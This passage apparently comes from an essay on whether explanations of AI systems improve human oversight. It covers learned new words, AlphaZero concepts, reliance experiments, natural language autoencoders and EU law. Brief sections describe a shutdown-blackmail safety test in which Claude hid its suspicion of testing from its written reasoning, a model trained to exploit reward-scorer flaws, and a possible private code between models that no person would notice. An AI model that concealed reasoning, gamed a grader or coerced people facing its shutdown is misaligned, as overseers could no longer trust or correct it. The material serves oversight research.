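Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim showed how a language model can acquire such a word. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the token produced the desired kind of answer. They made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

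Both words taught a human concept to a machine, but an overseer needs words that teach a machine's concepts to people. Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim moved a little closer to this in a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model to describe in ordinary English what each word meant. To check a description, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect.

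Some of the descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that people see as unrelated to the concept but that change the model's answers in a similar way. They suggest that the model groups some words differently than people do. Someone could use a machine-only synonym to control a model without knowing why it works.

A word is more useful when people also learn what it applies to. In the Island Game, participants practised recognising pairs before they saw the rule about making two of them. Without the concept of a pair, the rule would have been much longer. Muggleton and colleagues found that logic programs were harder to understand when they contained invented concepts with meaningless names. The experiments with new words measured how the words affected models. To show that such a word can convey a machine concept to people, researchers would have to teach people the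 word and test whether they could predict how the model applies it to new cases.

### Concepts that fail the filter

If the grandmasters' improvement was real, people can learn at least some of the concepts in C_M \ C_H, so those concepts are not alien. But the study can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, because the eight successes out of 13 came from a set left after the teachability filter had removed 976 of every 1,000 candidates.

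Most of the rejected candidates may not have been interesting, since Schut and colleagues expected many of their initial vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position. Others may have been real concepts that the student network could have learned from more or better examples, and a few may have been alien concepts. The filter does not distinguish between these cases. The search would also have missed any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in the activations.

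Whether a network can learn a concept is also an imperfect guide to whether a person can. The student network had the same architecture as AlphaZero and some of the same training, so it might easily learn something that no grandmaster could. Grandmasters might also learn concepts that the student could not, especially if they were taught differently. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so that its replies show them why their plans fail.

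Researchers could learn more by retesting the rejected candidates. They would first alter each direction inside the network and keep the ones that change AlphaZero's choice of move. They could then try to teach these to strong players in several ways, with a control group that studied random positions. If a concept affected many of AlphaZero's moves and nobody learned it from any of the lessons, it would be a much better candidate for an alien concept than one that had only failed the filter.

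Selecting the most teachable concepts makes sense when the aim is to improve people's chess, because nobody is worse off if a good idea remains undiscovered. It is riskier in oversight, where a developer who explained only those concepts might leave out the one that leads an AI system to act harmfully.

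## Whether explanations improve overseers' judgment

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had spent their lives on chess. Most overseers have less time or expertise. A claims assessor may have three minutes for each case, and a doctor who consults a diagnostic system often does so because she is unsure herself. An explanation that convinced a researcher after weeks of work may not help the person who has to act on it, and may even lead her to accept results she would otherwise have questioned.

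### Experiments with people

To test whether explanations improve people's judgment, researchers ask people to judge cases with a system's advice and show only some of them an explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw only its estimates, while others also saw how much weight it gave to each fact about the apartment. People who could see a formula that used two facts were better at predicting its estimates, so in that sense they understood it better. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing when it badly misjudged an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

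For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI system performed about equally well, including judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right.

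*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for chatbots. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and in nine of those the person submitted the same wrong answer. In a larger, preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this, and it explained half of its answers. An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on its wrong answers when it linked to sources or gave an inconsistent explanation.

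Explanations can also help a great deal. In one experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers inspected pictures of electronic products for defects. Some saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the part of the picture that made the system suspect a defect. Their median error rate was one-fifth that of workers who saw the system's verdict without a heatmap.

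Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help to the extent that they let people check the advice. This would account for the difference between the two experiments. A heatmap shows a worker where to look, so he can see for himself whether the part is damaged. Without sources, Theta's explanations gave people more claims they could not check.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled studies with 4,589 participants to make sense of such mixed results. An earlier analysis of classification tasks, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), found that people did better when supported by an AI system that explained its answers, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference, while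 the studies' risk of bias affected the results. Researchers who compare explained advice with no advice can therefore mistake a benefit of the AI's answer for a benefit of the explanation.

Most overseers also do the same job for months, so a single-session study may underestimate how much they could learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should study how people learn to work with an AI system, including through feedback. Theta's users never found out which of their answers were right, so they couldn't learn when to trust its explanations the way a radiologist can from later biopsy results.

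### How accuracy and accepted errors can rise together

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and an overseer accepts or rejects each one. Explanations make her more willing to accept both kinds:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Correct judgments | 60 + 10 = 70 | 76 + 3 = 79 |

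Her correct judgments rise from 70 to 79, which would count as a success in a study that measured only accuracy. But she now lets through 17 errors instead of 10, and she would have made 80 correct judgments by accepting everything without reading it.

The explanations have made her worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Without them, she accepted 75% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. With them, she accepts 95% and 85%, a difference of 10 points. Her accuracy improved because the system is usually right and she now agrees with it more often. If she accepted right and wrong outputs at the same rates from a system that was right only half the time, as Theta was, explanations would lower her accuracy from 62.5% to 55%.

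With the explanations, the overseer accepts 16 right outputs that she would otherwise have rejected, but also seven more errors. The explanations are worth having only if accepting an error does less than 16 ÷ 7, or about 2.3, times as much harm as rejecting a right output. That might be true for film recommendations, but not for drug doses.

### Who the explanation is for

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, one that closes the gap between what a person's best theory leads her to expect and what happened. They have scientific theories in mind, but the idea also applies to individuals. Two people with different expectations have different gaps, so an explanation that helps one may be useless to the other.

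People can ask the same question about an AI system's decision and need different answers. If a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because the system gave her a credit score of 550, she may want to know what she could change before she applies again. A regulator who asks why the score was 550 may want to know whether the system treats people from her neighbourhood differently, and an engineer may want to know whether it misread her income. A list of the most active neurons might help the engineer, but it would be useless to Lucie.

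The explanation also has to use concepts the receiver has or can learn in the time available. Cappelen and Dever point out that translation works only if the sender and the receiver have access to the same contents. This limits how far the results of any one experiment generalise. Heatmaps helped factory workers partly because the workers already knew what a defect looks like, and a newcomer might not recognise the damage that the same heatmap highlighted.

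### Turning activations into English

A machine interpreter could in principle write an explanation for any activation, in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed such a method at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model that researchers want to understand:

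1. The verbalizer receives the activation from one layer at one token, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets of text about it.
2. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation.
3. The training program measures the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and it rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to a smaller one.

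This procedure doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and at first the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those summaries.

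The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average error were 0.5 for the mean and 0.15 for the reconstruction, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A high score means the text contains most of the information the reconstructor needs to recover the activation.

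### What the reconstruction score leaves open

Another network reads the texts in this procedure, so the two models could in theory develop a private code, for example by encoding information in word order that no person would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the models were probably relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

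That meaning can still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes between identifying an activation and explaining what it does. It gives the hypothetical example of a text which reports that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might barely change the score.

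Experiments on real NLA texts partly support this worry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the passage a model had been reading, and found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the trend was noisy, and deleting false claims on a related subject hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. For example, a text about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the passage never mentioned, and this false claim would still help the reconstructor find roughly the right activation. The rate of false claims did not fall during training. The researchers recommend reading the texts for recurring themes and checking important claims in other ways.

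A better reconstruction score does not always mean a more useful text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, throughout training. The texts soon revealed more about which technique the model was using on a maths problem and when a book had been written. With further training they revealed less about both, although reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer may have replaced these details with others that helped the reconstructor more but were less useful to an auditor. Near the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing had another language model reward true statements and penalise false ones, which reduced false claims. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges.

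Even a close reconstruction may not preserve everything that affects behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) edited a model's activations to imitate the effect of changing the prompt. The results suggest that closely matching the activations may not be enough to reproduce the change in the model's answers, and that training the edits to match the answers works better.

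The reconstruction score also involves no human reader. An auditor who reads that a model is "trying to mislead the grader" may imagine a resentful employee and expect sabotage elsewhere, even if the text refers to something much narrower, such as a habit of adding whatever words earned a reward in training. To find out whether people read the texts correctly, researchers would have to ask them to predict the model's behaviour in new cases, with and without the texts.

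### What machine interpreters can do for an auditor

The best argument for NLAs is that they can suggest explanations nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The NLA texts referred to Russian well before the reply, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They could confirm this from the data without trusting the NLA.

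NLA texts can also reveal what a model's written reasoning leaves out. In one safety test, Claude learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude could have blackmailed him but did not. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but an NLA text described the situation as a "constructed scenario". Such references generally became less common when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the texts tracked the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

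In another experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores answers. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. NLAs may also remain useful when developers update a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they work on lightly retrained versions with little loss in reconstruction quality.

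In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, a function called randomNum(max, min) multiplied a random fraction by its first input, rounded the result down and added its second input. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

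The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts of many such behaviours and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter them. Its predictions did not improve with access to an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that answers questions about activations. The NLA texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly presented that part as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the change altered the behaviour.

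This nearly meets the definition of transfer, but the reader was a machine. The agents that found the planted flaw were machines too, so neither experiment directly shows what a human overseer would gain. Together they suggest that NLAs are better at giving clues about what a model represents internally than at predicting what would change its behaviour.

### Explaining the interpreter

An NLA is itself a learned system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the verbalizer may infer things the activation doesn't contain. An overseer who doesn't understand the first model now has to worry about the verbalizer too, and using a third model to explain the verbalizer would raise the same problem.

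She can avoid this regress if she has an independent way to test the interpreter. People used thermometers long before physicists could explain heat, because they could check them against melting ice and boiling water. Similarly, she can test an NLA by changing the model's activations and seeing whether the model behaves as the text predicts. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the couplet about the carrot, the NLA text also showed "rabbit" as a planned rhyme. The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Claude then used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme about half the time.

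Šekrst and Geld want auditors to use tests of this kind routinely and to label any untested claim about an activation's purpose as a hypothesis. They also point out that the tests are least conclusive where auditors most need them. If the texts mention testing less often when prompts are realistic, something in the model must be responding to realism, but this could be either a belief that it is being tested or a response to artificial wording.

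English limits the method because a verbalizer trained to write it fluently will tend to use the categories people already have. If a model relied on a concept people don't have, the verbalizer might describe it with the nearest familiar phrase. An overseer who read that phrase would be more confident than if she had seen an unlabeled pattern.

### What the law requires

European law already assumes that people can receive a useful account of a machine's decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian woman relied on this right after a mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient.

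In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in her case, C-203/22, that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficient. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

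In effect, the Court asked for an explanation that is both faithful and useful to the person who receives it. Its suggestion is practical because a company can produce this explanation by rerunning the network, as in the example of the applicant with a smaller debt. But the explanation is useful only if she recognises what the data describe. If the network used 100,000 numbers about her social media activity, the smallest change that reversed the decision might involve hundreds of them and mean nothing to her.

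Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

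Experiments with people suggest that explanations meant to help overseers interpret a system's output can also make them more likely to accept its errors. Regulators could check for this by asking companies to measure how often overseers accept right and wrong outputs, with and without the explanations.

### Where the chain breaks

For an explanation to improve an overseer's judgment, someone has to find what drives the system's behaviour, describe it and teach it to the overseer, who then has to apply it to new cases. The arguments for expecting people to understand machines support different steps in this process, so which step fails depends on which argument's assumptions are wrong.

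An auditor may assume that a fluent explanation describes the process that produced the answer. If it doesn't, nobody has found the cause, and any judgment that relies on the explanation is unsupported. For example, an auditor who accepts Claude's explanation that it added two numbers by carrying the 1 has a clear description of a method Claude didn't use.

If a system divides the same world into different categories than people do, researchers can still find a pattern it has learned and show that the pattern affects behaviour. But they can't describe the pattern accurately, because every available word covers the wrong cases. People may still be able to learn it from examples, as the grandmasters may have done.

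Some patterns may have no explanation short enough for a person to take in, though Deutsch's view gives reason to hope otherwise. Researchers could then find the pattern and describe it exactly, perhaps as a formula over two million pixel values, but the pathologist could not learn to recognise it, however the description was worded.

An overseer may have a true account of how a system handles the cases she studied, and still guess how it handles other cases by imagining what a person would do. If the system lacks human cognitive architecture, her understanding may fail only then, when she uses what she has learned.

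Explanations can also fail to improve overseers' judgment when all these assumptions hold. Theta's explanations were in plain English and used concepts everyone had, but people still agreed with more of its wrong answers.
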